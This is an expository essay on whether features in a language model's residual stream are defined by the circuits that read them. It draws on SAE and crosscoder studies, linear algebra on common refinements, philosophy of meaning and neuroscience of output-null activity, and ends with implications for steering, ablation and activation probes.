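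Instead, an element was usually active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer differed between tokens. If an element's strength across the layers is treated as a probability distribution, its variance for one token was about 1% of its variance over all tokens, so the spread was about a tenth as wide. Elements were active at more layers in larger models, where neighbouring layers have more similar vectors. Applying a learned transformation to each layer to bring them all into the same coordinates changed little.

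The SAE keeps a fixed number of elements, often 32, so a feature can drop out when stronger ones appear, even if it remains in the stream. The information therefore doesn't necessarily disappear after one layer. But a researcher who used this dictionary to describe what two layers read at one token would usually get two different lists of features.

A crosscoder combines the vectors from several layers into one set of feature strengths, then rebuilds each layer with its own set of directions. The same feature can therefore point in different directions at different layers. Barez and colleagues explain that this removes duplicate features and lets a circuit skip layers where a feature only persists.

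In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the elements of a crosscoder span layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers in each of four models and measured how much an element's strength changed when they set one layer's input to zero. They divided the sum of these changes by the largest change, giving a score from 1, if only one layer affects the element, to 8, if all affect it equally. The average score was about 2. The same calculation on the sizes of the elements' output directions gave a score above 7, which had made the elements appear to belong to every layer.

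An element that depends on two layers could still describe a feature present in all eight, because the vectors are similar enough that one layer's vector can predict another's. Demou and colleagues' other results suggest this is not the whole explanation. Many of the elements that depended on few layers responded to surface patterns such as digits, and the elements of standard crosscoders were worse at detecting known concepts than those of single-layer SAEs.

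Their revised version hides random layers from the encoder during training and builds each element's directions from a small set of patterns that all the elements share. It roughly doubled the score, but hiding layers rewards elements for using several, so the rise alone is weak evidence of shared structure. The reconstruction error also fell by 25 to 50%, even though the encoder had less information during training, and the new elements detected concepts better than those of single-layer SAEs. Several layers do seem to share some structure, which standard training fails to find.

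Kaneko and colleagues tried a stricter form of sharing, with one encoder for all layers and a separate decoder for each. This method preserved the output worst of the eight they compared. The encoder may have been too small to cover every layer, since it had 16 elements per dimension of the stream, while Lawson and colleagues used 64 in their main analyses.

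## Is the common refinement of the readers' bases a canonical basis?

Output training adds up the effects of all the readers, which discards information about which reader uses which variable. The alternative is to keep each reader's decomposition and split the space until every reader's blocks can be built from one set of parts. Suppose the stream has three axes, for colour, shape and size. One reader treats colour and shape as a single block and size as another. A second reader keeps colour separate and treats shape and size as a block. The three axes are a common refinement of the two decompositions, because we can recover either reader's blocks by grouping the axes. The proposal is to take the coarsest common refinement, which makes only the splits that some reader requires.

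A common refinement of the readers' bases would be a natural candidate for a canonical basis. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (its units do not split further). No one seems to have published an attempt to construct a common refinement for a trained model's readers. Standard linear algebra is enough to determine whether one can exist, at least for simplified readers.

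### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical features. Leask and colleagues tested this by training eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 elements, on one layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

To test completeness, the researchers added elements from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added element carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and the researchers swap the matching elements instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so they counted an element as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest SAE were new. Adding them to the smallest SAE cut its squared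 error by almost 10%. One of the new elements, which was active on the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

To test whether an SAE's directions are atomic, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 elements and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The "Einstein" direction, for example, split into elements for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching direction out of five 73% of the time.

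The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The best four directions from a random dictionary of that size would explain about 5%, so the parts reflect real structure. But the unexplained 45% could include something specific to Einstein, like the separate elephant label that commenters wanted in Bushnaq's example.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K elements from one dictionary, and that the data contain varied enough combinations of these elements. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can fit the data with fewer active elements, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K active elements. From a second theorem, they predict that as SAEs get larger, they recover more of the original dictionary's elements, starting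 with the most common.

They tested the prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 elements had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 elements. Some features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned. In the SAE with 512 elements, a feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of cases of "ab". With 2,048 elements, it was active on 24%, because "ab" had its own element. With 131,072 elements, the "a" feature was active on 95% of cases again, even though "ab" still had its own element.

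This effect went away when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active elements as the largest, so splitting may result from too much sparsity. That could explain part of the disagreement, since the GPT-2 SAEs had only 35 to 44 active elements at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. They have not yet tested residual streams.

Their uniqueness theorem also doesn't mention readers. If each input contains one of Bushnaq's 1,000 animals, K is 1, and the animals are the only efficient dictionary. There are only 50 attributes, but all 50 are active at once, far more than 2K. That makes them inefficient by the theorem's definition but doesn't rule them out, and the circuits that read size would still use them.

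Zhang and Wang (2026) object in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers usually adopt criteria such as uniqueness and atomicity without justifying them. They derive five criteria from the purpose of an explanation: no redundancy, completeness, one concept per feature, no dead features and few active features per input. They add that meeting all five is not enough for causal use, which also depends on how later layers use the features. The common refinement starts from this dependence on later layers.

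### Refining what the readers distinguish

Each reader sorts activation vectors into classes that it can't tell apart. To refine these classes, put two vectors together only if no reader can distinguish them:

x ~ x' if and only if r(x) = r(x') for every reader r

Mathematicians call this common refinement the join of the partitions. It always exists and is unique, and any feature relative to one of the readers has a single value within each of its classes. It therefore meets the uniqueness and completeness requirements for any set of readers.

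Unfortunately, the common refinement carries almost no information. If a set of linear readers jointly covers every direction, only the zero vector lies in all their null spaces, so each class contains a single vector. In GPT-2 small, the input matrix of one MLP is enough to cause this. The refinement then only separates each vector from every other, and it does this equally in every basis, so it singles out no directions.

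Thresholds make the classes larger but cause a different problem. In the two-by-two example, the red neuron sorts the objects by colour and the square neuron sorts them by shape, so the common refinement has four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. By the standard of Leask and colleagues, these are composites, and "red" and "square" are the atomic parts. Splitting a concept into its parts produces more general classes, but refining a partition of the inputs produces more specific ones. With 20 independent yes-or-no variables, each read by its own neuron, the refinement would have 1,048,576 classes instead of 20 features.

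### Refining the subspaces

To get directions, we can refine subspaces instead of classes. Suppose one reader splits the space into a direct sum of subspaces U_1, U_2 and so on, meaning that every vector can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace. Another reader splits the same space into W_1, W_2 and so on.

Each part of a common refinement lies in the intersection of one U and one W, so a common refinement exists only if the intersections together span the space. If they do, the non-zero intersections are the coarsest common refinement.

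There is an equivalent test with projections. Let P_i be the matrix that keeps the piece of a vector in U_i and discards the rest, and let Q_j do the same for W_j. A common refinement exists exactly when

P_i Q_j = Q_j P_i for every i and j

If there is a refinement, each projection keeps some of its parts and drops the others, so the order in which the projections are applied makes no difference. Conversely, if the projections commute, then for any vector x, P_i Q_j x lies in both U_i and W_j. Adding these vectors over all i and j gives x, so the intersections span the space.

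Two pairs of axes in a plane show how easily this fails. One reader uses the horizontal and vertical axes, and the other uses the same axes rotated by 30 degrees. Each of the four intersections is a pair of different lines through the origin, which meet only at zero. The projections onto the first axis of each pair are

P = [1, 0; 0, 0] and Q = [0.75, 0.43; 0.43, 0.25]

and multiplying them in the two orders gives

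PQ = [0.75, 0.43; 0, 0] and QP = [0.75, 0; 0.43, 0]

The two decompositions have a common refinement only if the rotation angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. Both readers have already split the plane into lines, which can't be split further, so even a one-degree rotation rules out a common refinement.

In the four-animal example, the readers for size, furriness and tail length each ignore a plane. For each plane, a common refinement must contain two directions that span it, and the attribute axes are the only basis that does this for all three. The elephant reader ignores the plane x1 − x2 − x3 = 0, which would also have to contain two of the axes. It contains none, because x1 − x2 − x3 is 1 at (1, 0, 0) and −1 at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The four readers therefore have no common refinement.

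The failure extends beyond the example. A single neuron ignores a subspace with one dimension fewer than the stream. A basis for a 768-dimensional stream has 768 elements, so leaving out one at a time gives only 768 such subspaces. But one MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Unless at least three quarters of them repeat the input direction of another neuron, up to scale, the neurons of that layer have no common refinement. This seems to me decisive against the exact version of the proposal, at least if each neuron counts as a reader.

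### Readers that give the same directions different weights

A weaker hope is that the readers use the same variables but give them different weights. Recall that the matrix G_r records how strongly reader r responds to a change in each direction. The hope is that every reader's matrix has the form

G_r = A D_r A^T

where A is the same for all readers and D_r is diagonal. The columns of A are the shared read directions, and the entries of D_r are the weights that reader r gives them.

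If A is square and invertible, two readers are enough to find it. Multiplying one matrix by the inverse of the other gives

G_1 G_2^−1 = A D_1 D_2^−1 A^−1

The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of A, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of the two readers' weights. If all the ratios differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to scale. The matching dictionary elements are the columns of (A^T)^−1. Moving the activation along one of these changes its dot product with only one read direction.

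For example, let the shared read directions be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reader 1 gives them weights of 2 and 1, and reader 2 gives both a weight of 1. Then

G_1 = [2.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

G_2 = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

G_1 G_2^−1 = [2, −0.75; 0, 1]

The eigenvectors of the product are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as they should be. The eigenvectors of the sum G_1 + G_2 would have been mixtures of these two directions.

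This method, called joint diagonalisation, always succeeds for two readers whose matrices are positive definite, meaning that they respond to a change in any direction. In d dimensions, the two symmetric matrices contain d² + d independent numbers. A shared basis and two diagonal matrices have the same number of free parameters, once the scale of each basis vector is fixed. So finding a basis that two such readers share is no evidence that the network has one.

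The third reader is the first test of whether readers share a basis. Once two readers have fixed A, the third shares their directions only if A^−1 G_3 (A^T)^−1 is also diagonal, which imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. In a stream of 768 dimensions that is 294,528 conditions, too many to meet by accident. In the example, suppose reader 3 responds equally in every direction, so that G_3 is the identity matrix. Then A^−1 G_3 (A^T)^−1 is [1.56, −0.94; −0.94, 1.56], which is far from diagonal, so reader 3 does not share the other two readers' directions.

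### Attention heads and more features than dimensions

Attention heads complicate the test. They should be compared by their QK matrices, since, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) emphasises, these don't depend on the coordinates inside a head. A shared description of several heads would write each one's QK matrix as A D_h B^T, with the same query directions in A and the same key directions in B. The singular value decomposition that Franco and Crovella used gives each head its own pair of orthogonal bases, whereas the shared pair need not be orthogonal.

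The second complication is that a head in GPT-2 small has rank at most 64, so its matrix has no inverse. If two heads share no read direction, the basis that suits both isn't unique, because we can rotate the directions within each head's subspace and change the weight matrices to match. Low-rank readers therefore share a basis too easily, and only groups whose subspaces overlap provide a test. A common numerical fix is to add a small multiple of the identity to each matrix to make it invertible, but this is like giving every reader a little of reader 3, which failed the test.

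A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 avoids inverses and also allows more features than dimensions. Stack the readers' matrices into a three-way array and write it with R shared directions. For symmetric matrices, the directions are unique, apart from order and scale, if

2 k_A + k_D ≥ 2R + 2

Here k_A is the largest number such that every set of k_A columns of A is linearly independent. k_D is the same quantity for the table of weights that the readers give each direction, with one row per reader and one column per direction.

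The four-animal example just meets this condition. Any three of the four read directions (three attributes and the elephant) are linearly independent, so k_A is 3. Each reader uses one direction, so k_D is 4. With R = 4, both sides equal 10. The readers' matrices therefore determine all four directions, even though the space has only three dimensions.

However, the directions that these circuits read do not form a dictionary that adds up to the activation. Kruskal's theorem can recover the features that Bushnaq's circuits use, but his third assumption still fails.

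In a stream of 768 dimensions, the condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 1,534 directions, however many readers there are, while SAEs often have tens of thousands of elements. Larger sets may also be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the shared set is useful only if it is much smaller than a list of every neuron's input direction, since that list always fits the neurons' matrices and explains nothing.

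SAE researchers use a related condition. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a vector has only one description with at most m active elements if every set of 2m elements in the dictionary is linearly independent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the descriptions are nearly unique under a similar, approximate condition. Both results concern how a dictionary describes activations, whereas Kruskal's condition applied to readers concerns the directions the network reads.

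### Approximate agreement and the choice of readers

No trained network will satisfy these equations exactly. Researchers in signal processing often solve an approximate version, looking for the A that makes all the matrices A^−1 G_r (A^T)^−1 as close to diagonal as possible. This search returns an A even when the readers share no basis, so the score needs a baseline. A researcher could get one by rotating each reader's matrix at random and repeating the search. If the real matrices come no closer to diagonal than the rotated ones, the result is little evidence that the readers share a basis.

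The common refinement can also be unstable. Suppose the matrix G_1 G_2^−1 should be [2, 0; 0, 1], but measurement error changes the zero in the top row to 0.01. One eigenvector turns by about 0.6 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1 instead, the same error turns it by 45 degrees. So two features that every reader weights in nearly the same proportion can't be separated reliably. Reporting the plane they span would be more honest, but the researcher would then have to choose how close the proportions must be to group two features, and the decomposition would no longer be unique.

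Approximation helps most when the readers' axes are nearly aligned. If a reader's axes differ from the shared ones by one degree, a unit of one shared feature changes the reader's value for the other by less than 0.02. At 30 degrees, the change is 0.5, which is too large to ignore.

The common refinement also depends on which readers are included. The three attribute readers have one, but it no longer exists once the elephant reader is added. At the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, a researcher could include only that layer's heads, or all 223 readings by later components. Leaving out readers that barely affect the output would make agreement more likely, but this requires a cutoff, and which readers pass it depends on the data. Training a model further can also add new readers. So a common refinement, when one exists, is canonical only for a particular set of readers.

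The closest experiments compare functions instead of readers. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for a linear map that splits a layer's activations into one block for each of two functions and one for everything else. It starts with maps that only reorder the coordinates, then allows rotations and less constrained maps. The common refinement of two functions would need a fourth block, for variables that both use.

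### One refined dictionary or several small ones

The choice between one shared dictionary and several separate ones depends partly on description length. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting a model as simpler parts that compute the same thing, and call this a compressive refinement if the new description is no longer than the old one.

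Their worked example is a classifier that maps 64 inputs to scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. A single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version in which an animal head and a colour head both read a hidden representation of four numbers takes 1,824, and removing the colour head's connection to that representation reduces the total to 1,744. This refinement removes a reader that did not need the representation. It doesn't find a basis for two readers that both need the same vector.

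The table applies the same accounting to Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes. We count one unit for each number needed to write down the dictionary's directions in the 50-dimensional subspace, and one for each edge from a dictionary element to a circuit.

| Dictionary | Directions | Total, one circuit per feature | Total, two circuits per feature | Total, ten circuits per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
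| 1,000 animals | 50,000 | 101,000 | 152,000 | 560,000 |
| 50 attributes | 2,500 | 52,550 | 102,600 | 503,000 |
| Each circuit with its own family | 52,500 | 53,550 | 54,600 | 63,000 |

If only one circuit reads each feature, separate families need no fewer numbers than the attributes alone, because the 50 edges from the attributes to an elephant circuit are the same 50 numbers as the elephant direction. With two circuits per feature, separate families need about half as many numbers, and with ten they need an eighth as many. The argument for more than one dictionary therefore depends on how often several circuits in a trained model read the same direction outside the shared basis.

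## What should "feature" mean when the readers disagree?

If circuits in a trained model read the same vector in conflicting ways, "the model represents X here" has no settled meaning. Researchers could use "feature" to mean what a single reader distinguishes, what a group of compatible readers shares, what the whole network responds to, or any label that helps a human analyst. These four definitions give different answers even in a small network where we know every reader.

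### One direction, four definitions

Suppose the network with four animals in three dimensions has all four of its readers: the elephant neuron and linear readers for size, furriness and tail length. A step along the elephant direction raises the output of both the elephant neuron and the size reader, but the size reader gives the same output for an elephant and a tiger. Suppose also that the elephant neuron raises the model's score for the word "tusks", and the other three readers raise the scores for "heavy", "furry" and "tail". We can then ask whether the model represents size, "elephant" and "tiger".

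If features belong to individual readers, a claim such as "represents size" is neither true nor false until it names a reader. It is true of the size reader and false of the elephant neuron, which outputs zero for both a large tiger and a small rabbit. "Represents tiger" is false of all four readers, because none of them separates tigers from the other three animals. Claims that name a reader are precise and easy to test, but every reader needs its own list of features.

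A feature could instead belong to a group of readers that agree, meaning that one basis gives each of them a single edge. The three attribute readers agree on the attribute axes, so size is a feature for that group and "elephant" is a combination. But the size, furriness and elephant readers also agree, since their read directions are linearly independent. In their basis, "elephant" is a feature and tail length is the combination:

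tail length = size − furriness − 1.73 × elephant reading

where the elephant reading is the neuron's input before its threshold. For the lizard, this gives −0.58 + 0.58 + 0.58 = 0.58, which is correct. Any three of the four readers form such a group, but all four together do not. This definition therefore needs a rule for forming groups, and it will work well only if a model's readers fall into clear clusters.

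Under the network-wide definition, X is a feature if the model's final output determines it. The four animals here produce four different outputs, so the output determines which animal is present. The definition therefore counts all seven ways of dividing the animals into two groups as features, although the network has readers for only four of them. "Tiger or not" is one of the other three. The definition can also count too few features. On a prompt where later layers cancel every contribution except the one to "tusks", size is no longer a feature, even though a component still computes it.

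The last option is to treat "feature" as the analyst's label. Someone who wants to filter out texts about tigers can say that the model represents "tiger", because the vector makes tigers easy to detect. Someone who wants to predict when the model will write "heavy" can say that it represents size. Each claim is true if the label serves the analyst's purpose, so the two claims don't contradict each other, but neither describes how the network computes anything.

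| Definition | "The model represents X here" is true if | Size | Elephant | Tiger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | A named reader's output determines X | Yes, for the size reader | Yes, for the elephant neuron | No |
| Agreeing group | X is part of a basis that suits the whole group | Depends on the group | Depends on the group | No |
| Whole network | The final output determines X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
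| Analyst's label | X helps the analyst predict or control the model | If useful | If useful | If useful |

### Meaning fixed by use

Philosophers have a similar dispute about what signs mean. In the consumer semantics that Ruth Millikan has developed since the 1980s, a sign's content depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumers' response to do what it evolved to do.

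One example is a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide it towards magnetic north and also down, away from the harmful oxygen near the surface. The magnets track magnetic north more reliably than they track oxygen. According to Millikan, they nevertheless represent the direction of oxygen-free water, because swimming that way helps the bacterium only if the water there is free of oxygen.

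This allows for error, which the formal definition of a reader-relative feature does not. Suppose the elephant neuron also fires on grey vans. By the formal definition, its feature is "elephant or grey van", so firing on a van is never an error. If training plays the role of evolution, the neuron represents elephants and firing on a van is an error, provided that raising the score for "tusks" reduced the training loss only when the text was about elephants. A researcher can't check this from the weights alone, because it depends on what happened during training.

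A well-known difficulty for the theory is that consumers can use the same sign in different ways. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive, which helps them only if there is danger. A wolf that hears the slap could use it to find a beaver. It is then unclear whether the slap means "danger" or "beaver here".

Millikan's theory can exclude the wolf, because it counts only consumers that evolved to cooperate with the sign's producer. That doesn't help with the elephant neuron and the size reader, since training shaped both of them, and the layers that write the vector, to reduce the same loss. If we look for one condition that makes both responses to the elephant vector succeed, we get "elephant", which is more specific than the size reader needs. With more consumers, the shared condition becomes more specific, as happened when we refined the classes that readers distinguish.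 It is more natural to say that the vector has a different content for each consumer, just as one alarm can mean "leave the building" to staff and "enter it" to firefighters. That amounts to defining features by reader, with a standard of correctness added.

### Brain activity that one reader ignores

Neuroscientists reached a similar view from experiments. While a monkey waits to make a planned reach, its muscles stay still even though neurons are active in its motor cortex, which sends signals to the muscles. Matthew Kaufman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that each muscle responds to a weighted sum of many neurons' firing rates, and that during preparation the changes in those rates cancel out in the sum. For instance, if a muscle responds to the sum of two firing rates, one neuron can go from 20 to 30 spikes per second while the other goes from 20 to 10, and the total remains 40. Activity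 that leaves the sum unchanged is called output-null, and activity that changes it is called output-potent.

The monkeys reached from a central point to targets along straight or curved paths. After seeing the target, they had to wait for a signal to move. Lebedev (2017) explains in *Cortical activity in the null space* that researchers had previously assumed that activity during the delay was a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to reach a threshold. Kaufman and colleagues also found evidence for the same mechanism between two cortical areas. Much of the preparatory activity in the premotor cortex cancelled out in its output to the primary motor cortex.

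Activity is null only relative to a reader, so researchers have to specify an output before they can look for null directions. For a task in which animals lick, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* defines the movement directions in each brain region as those along which activity best matches activity in the nuclei that drive licking, and the null directions as those perpendicular to them. If a researcher defined features by their effect on muscles, the plan for the reach would not count as a feature during the delay, although the cortex later uses it to produce the movement. The review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) emphasises that output-null activity is essential to the whole computation.

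The explanation is disputed. Lebedev argues that it appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found evidence against it in another area, the part of the frontal eye fields that controls smooth eye movements. Preparatory activity there predicted the movement that followed, which activity confined to a movement-null space should not do. They propose that later areas use this signal as a gain, a factor that multiplies the response to visual motion. When there is no visual motion, the product is zero whatever the gain, so the eye stays still.

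A signal can fail to cause a response either because the reader cannot detect it or because the reader detects it but also needs something else. The second case occurs with attention keys, which need a matching query. If changing a direction has no effect on a head for one prompt, the direction may still matter to that head for another.

Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, studied which activity passes between two visual areas of macaques, V1 and V2. They recorded populations of neurons in both areas at once and examined how one V1 population related to V2 and to a second V1 population (Simons Foundation, *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*, 2019). V2's fluctuations followed only a small subset of V1's activity patterns. According to the thesis *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018),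 these patterns were distinct from the largest fluctuations that V1 neurons shared with each other. A method that used only V1 activity and kept the directions with the most variance would therefore have missed much of what V2 followed.

The comparison with a second V1 population is a control that shows whether the small subset is specific to V2. The populations should be the same size, since a smaller one can follow fewer patterns. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* analyses recordings of 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons from anaesthetised primates. It draws two separate random samples of 37 V1 neurons, then compares the first sample with both V2 and the second sample. A similar test for a language model would compare two readers of the same rank, so that the size of their read subspaces could not explain a difference.

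Correlated fluctuations don't prove that V1 drives V2, since another area could influence both. Javadzadeh (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested influence directly by briefly silencing one of two visual areas in mice while recording the other. The set of neurons affected in the other area changed within a tenth of a second, and the influence of the higher area on V1 changed even faster when the images predicted a reward. A transformer's matrices always read the same subspaces after training because its weights are fixed, but the directions that affect a head's attention weights still depend on the keys in the prompt.

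### Defining a cell assembly by its reader

The closest parallel to a reader-relative feature is an argument about cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that each assembly represents a distinct mental entity and that strong connections hold its neurons together. *Neural syntax* (Buzsáki, 2010) argues that connections are not enough, because even a simple network can produce many combinations of active neurons and nothing in the combinations shows which ones are meaningful. On this view, an assembly exists only relative to a reader, such as a neuron that fires when enough of its inputs arrive within about 10 to 30 milliseconds. Two combinations of inputs that produce the same output in that neuron are equivalent for that neuron, but another neuron may distinguish them. The same equivalence relation defines a reader-relative feature,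 except that the version for assemblies adds a time window.

Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, tested the idea in four rats. They recorded the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which are connected in both directions, and used a statistical method to find groups of neurons, called assemblies, that fired together during sleep. In 347 pairs, an amygdala neuron tended to fire 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal assembly. In another 502 pairs, a prefrontal neuron tended to fire 10 to 30 milliseconds after an amygdala assembly.

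The researchers ran several controls to test whether a neuron was responding to each member of the assembly separately. The response remained well above the baseline when the one or two most influential members were silent, and it was larger than a model predicted from the effects of single members. Two different members firing one spike each produced a stronger response than one member firing twice, provided the spikes came within about 25 milliseconds of each other. Learning also changed the links between assemblies and readers.

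These results show that neurons respond to particular combinations of inputs, as Buzsáki's theory requires. They don't show that assemblies can be defined only by their readers, because Pompili and colleagues first found the assemblies from synchrony alone and then looked for readers. Their method would miss a combination that a reader detects but that rarely stands out statistically. They also point out that current techniques can't silence a chosen assembly at the right moment, so most of the evidence linking assemblies to readers is about timing.

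### The case against a complete list of features

In 2024, Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, criticised a stronger reader-blind view that he called the strong feature hypothesis. According to this view, a network computes entirely with variables stored as directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model, and researchers could make it safe by checking each entry. Smith accepted that networks store many variables as directions, but he doubted that all of their computation works this way.

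One of his arguments is that a variable can have a clear role without a clear meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Such a feature would be hard to interpret from only the texts that activate it. Smith saw a related problem in small Pythia models, where some SAE elements helped a circuit track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific. He concluded that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere.

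He also borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might look up an explicit rule about how knights move, but if applying a rule always required another explicit rule, the process would never end. At some point the system must behave correctly without consulting a rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may select a move because a search through many positions gave that move a higher value. The program represents its choice explicitly, but the reasons for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole.

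The arguments about counters and nouns support defining features by reader, since a reader's response shows what role a variable plays. But the argument about tacit knowledge is a problem for this definition too. The rule "knights move in an L-shape" does not vary from one activation vector to another, so no reader can sort vectors by it. A model could therefore follow a rule, or pursue a goal, that is not a feature for any of its readers.

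One commenter objected that existing methods can't distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith agreed that the linear part of the hypothesis was hard to test by itself. He later wrote that he should have been more confident and that researchers now mostly use SAEs to explore a model approximately and no longer expect to find its true variables.

### What reader-blind features are good for

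A reader-blind definition of "feature" has an advantage when the set of readers can change. Suppose that no component reads a certain direction, and a developer then fine-tunes the model so that a later head begins to use it. Under a reader-relative definition, the vector has gained a feature even if its numbers haven't changed, whereas under a reader-blind definition the feature was already there. For someone worried about what a model could do after a little more training, the information it could use matters as well as the information it already uses.

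If the dictionary is shared and doesn't depend on the reader, researchers can also use the same features to describe what earlier components write and what later components read, as in the Ivory Coast and Zambia example.

Despite these advantages, a reader-blind dictionary can be incomplete. An SAE trained on the four animals would probably have no element for size, even though a new head could read size. The most defensible use of such a dictionary is therefore to supply candidate features. A researcher can say that the model uses a candidate after finding a reader that responds to it, which is roughly the order Pompili and colleagues followed.

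### Steering, ablation, circuit graphs and monitors

The definition of "feature" affects how researchers should interpret common experiments. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, which changes many readers' inputs at once. The table shows the four readers' outputs when a researcher adds different vectors to a stream that represents a rabbit.

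| Added vector | Elephant neuron | Size reader | Furriness reader | Tail reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Elephant direction | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −1.15 |
| One unit of size | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.42 | 1.08 | −0.08 |

Adding the elephant direction activates the elephant neuron but also changes the other three readers. Adding a full unit of size activates the elephant neuron too, even though the rabbit is still furry. The vector in the last row avoids activating the elephant neuron by raising furriness and tail length as well as size. Because of the neuron's threshold, adding less than 0.58 units of size doesn't activate it either. The researcher can also edit the input of only the chosen readers, as in the experiments on Haiku's attention keys.

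A researcher who replied to Smith had tested steering vectors for many concepts and found that many did not steer well. The researcher took this as weak evidence that the model doesn't represent those concepts linearly, but the vectors' effects on other readers could also explain some of the failures.

A direction that detects a feature well may be a poor one to steer with. In the earlier example with features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the head detected the first feature by reading along (0.8, −0.6). But adding that direction to the stream adds 1.25 units of the first feature and removes 0.75 units of the second.

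Ablation, which removes a direction from the stream, has a similar problem. Removing the elephant direction from a tiger's vector leaves the elephant neuron's output at zero, but it raises the size reader's output from 0.58 to 0.77, because the vector has a component of −1/3 along that direction. A researcher who measured only the elephant neuron might conclude that the direction doesn't matter for tigers. A finding of no effect holds only for the reader measured and the inputs used.

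In a circuit graph, a reader can look complicated because the researcher drew the graph with a dictionary that suits other readers, as when 50 attributes feed one elephant circuit in Bushnaq's example. A neuron that really combined 50 unrelated variables would look much the same. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can redraw the neuron's inputs with a dictionary that includes its read direction, then check whether upstream components write to that direction as a unit. If a few components do, the original dictionary made the neuron look complicated.

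Finally, developers may want to monitor a model with a probe trained on its activations. The probe is a reader that had no part in the model's training, like the wolf that listens for beavers in Millikan's example. In the four-animal network, a probe along the tiger direction gives 1 for a tiger and −0.33 for every other animal, so it identifies tigers without error. That is enough for a monitor that only needs to detect mentions of tigers, even though no component of the model singles them out.

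Steering along the probe's direction would not reveal this. Adding the tiger direction to a rabbit changes its size from −0.58 to 0, its furriness from 0.58 to 1.15 and its tail length from −0.58 to 0. This changes the model's output, so the direction passes a causal test even though the model responds only to the three attributes. To show that the model uses "tiger", a researcher would need to find a reader whose response to tigers is more than the sum of its responses to size, furriness and tail length. Without such a reader, the developer also has less reason to expect the probe to keep working after further training, because the training loss doesn't directly penalise changes that move tigers away from the direction the probe reads.
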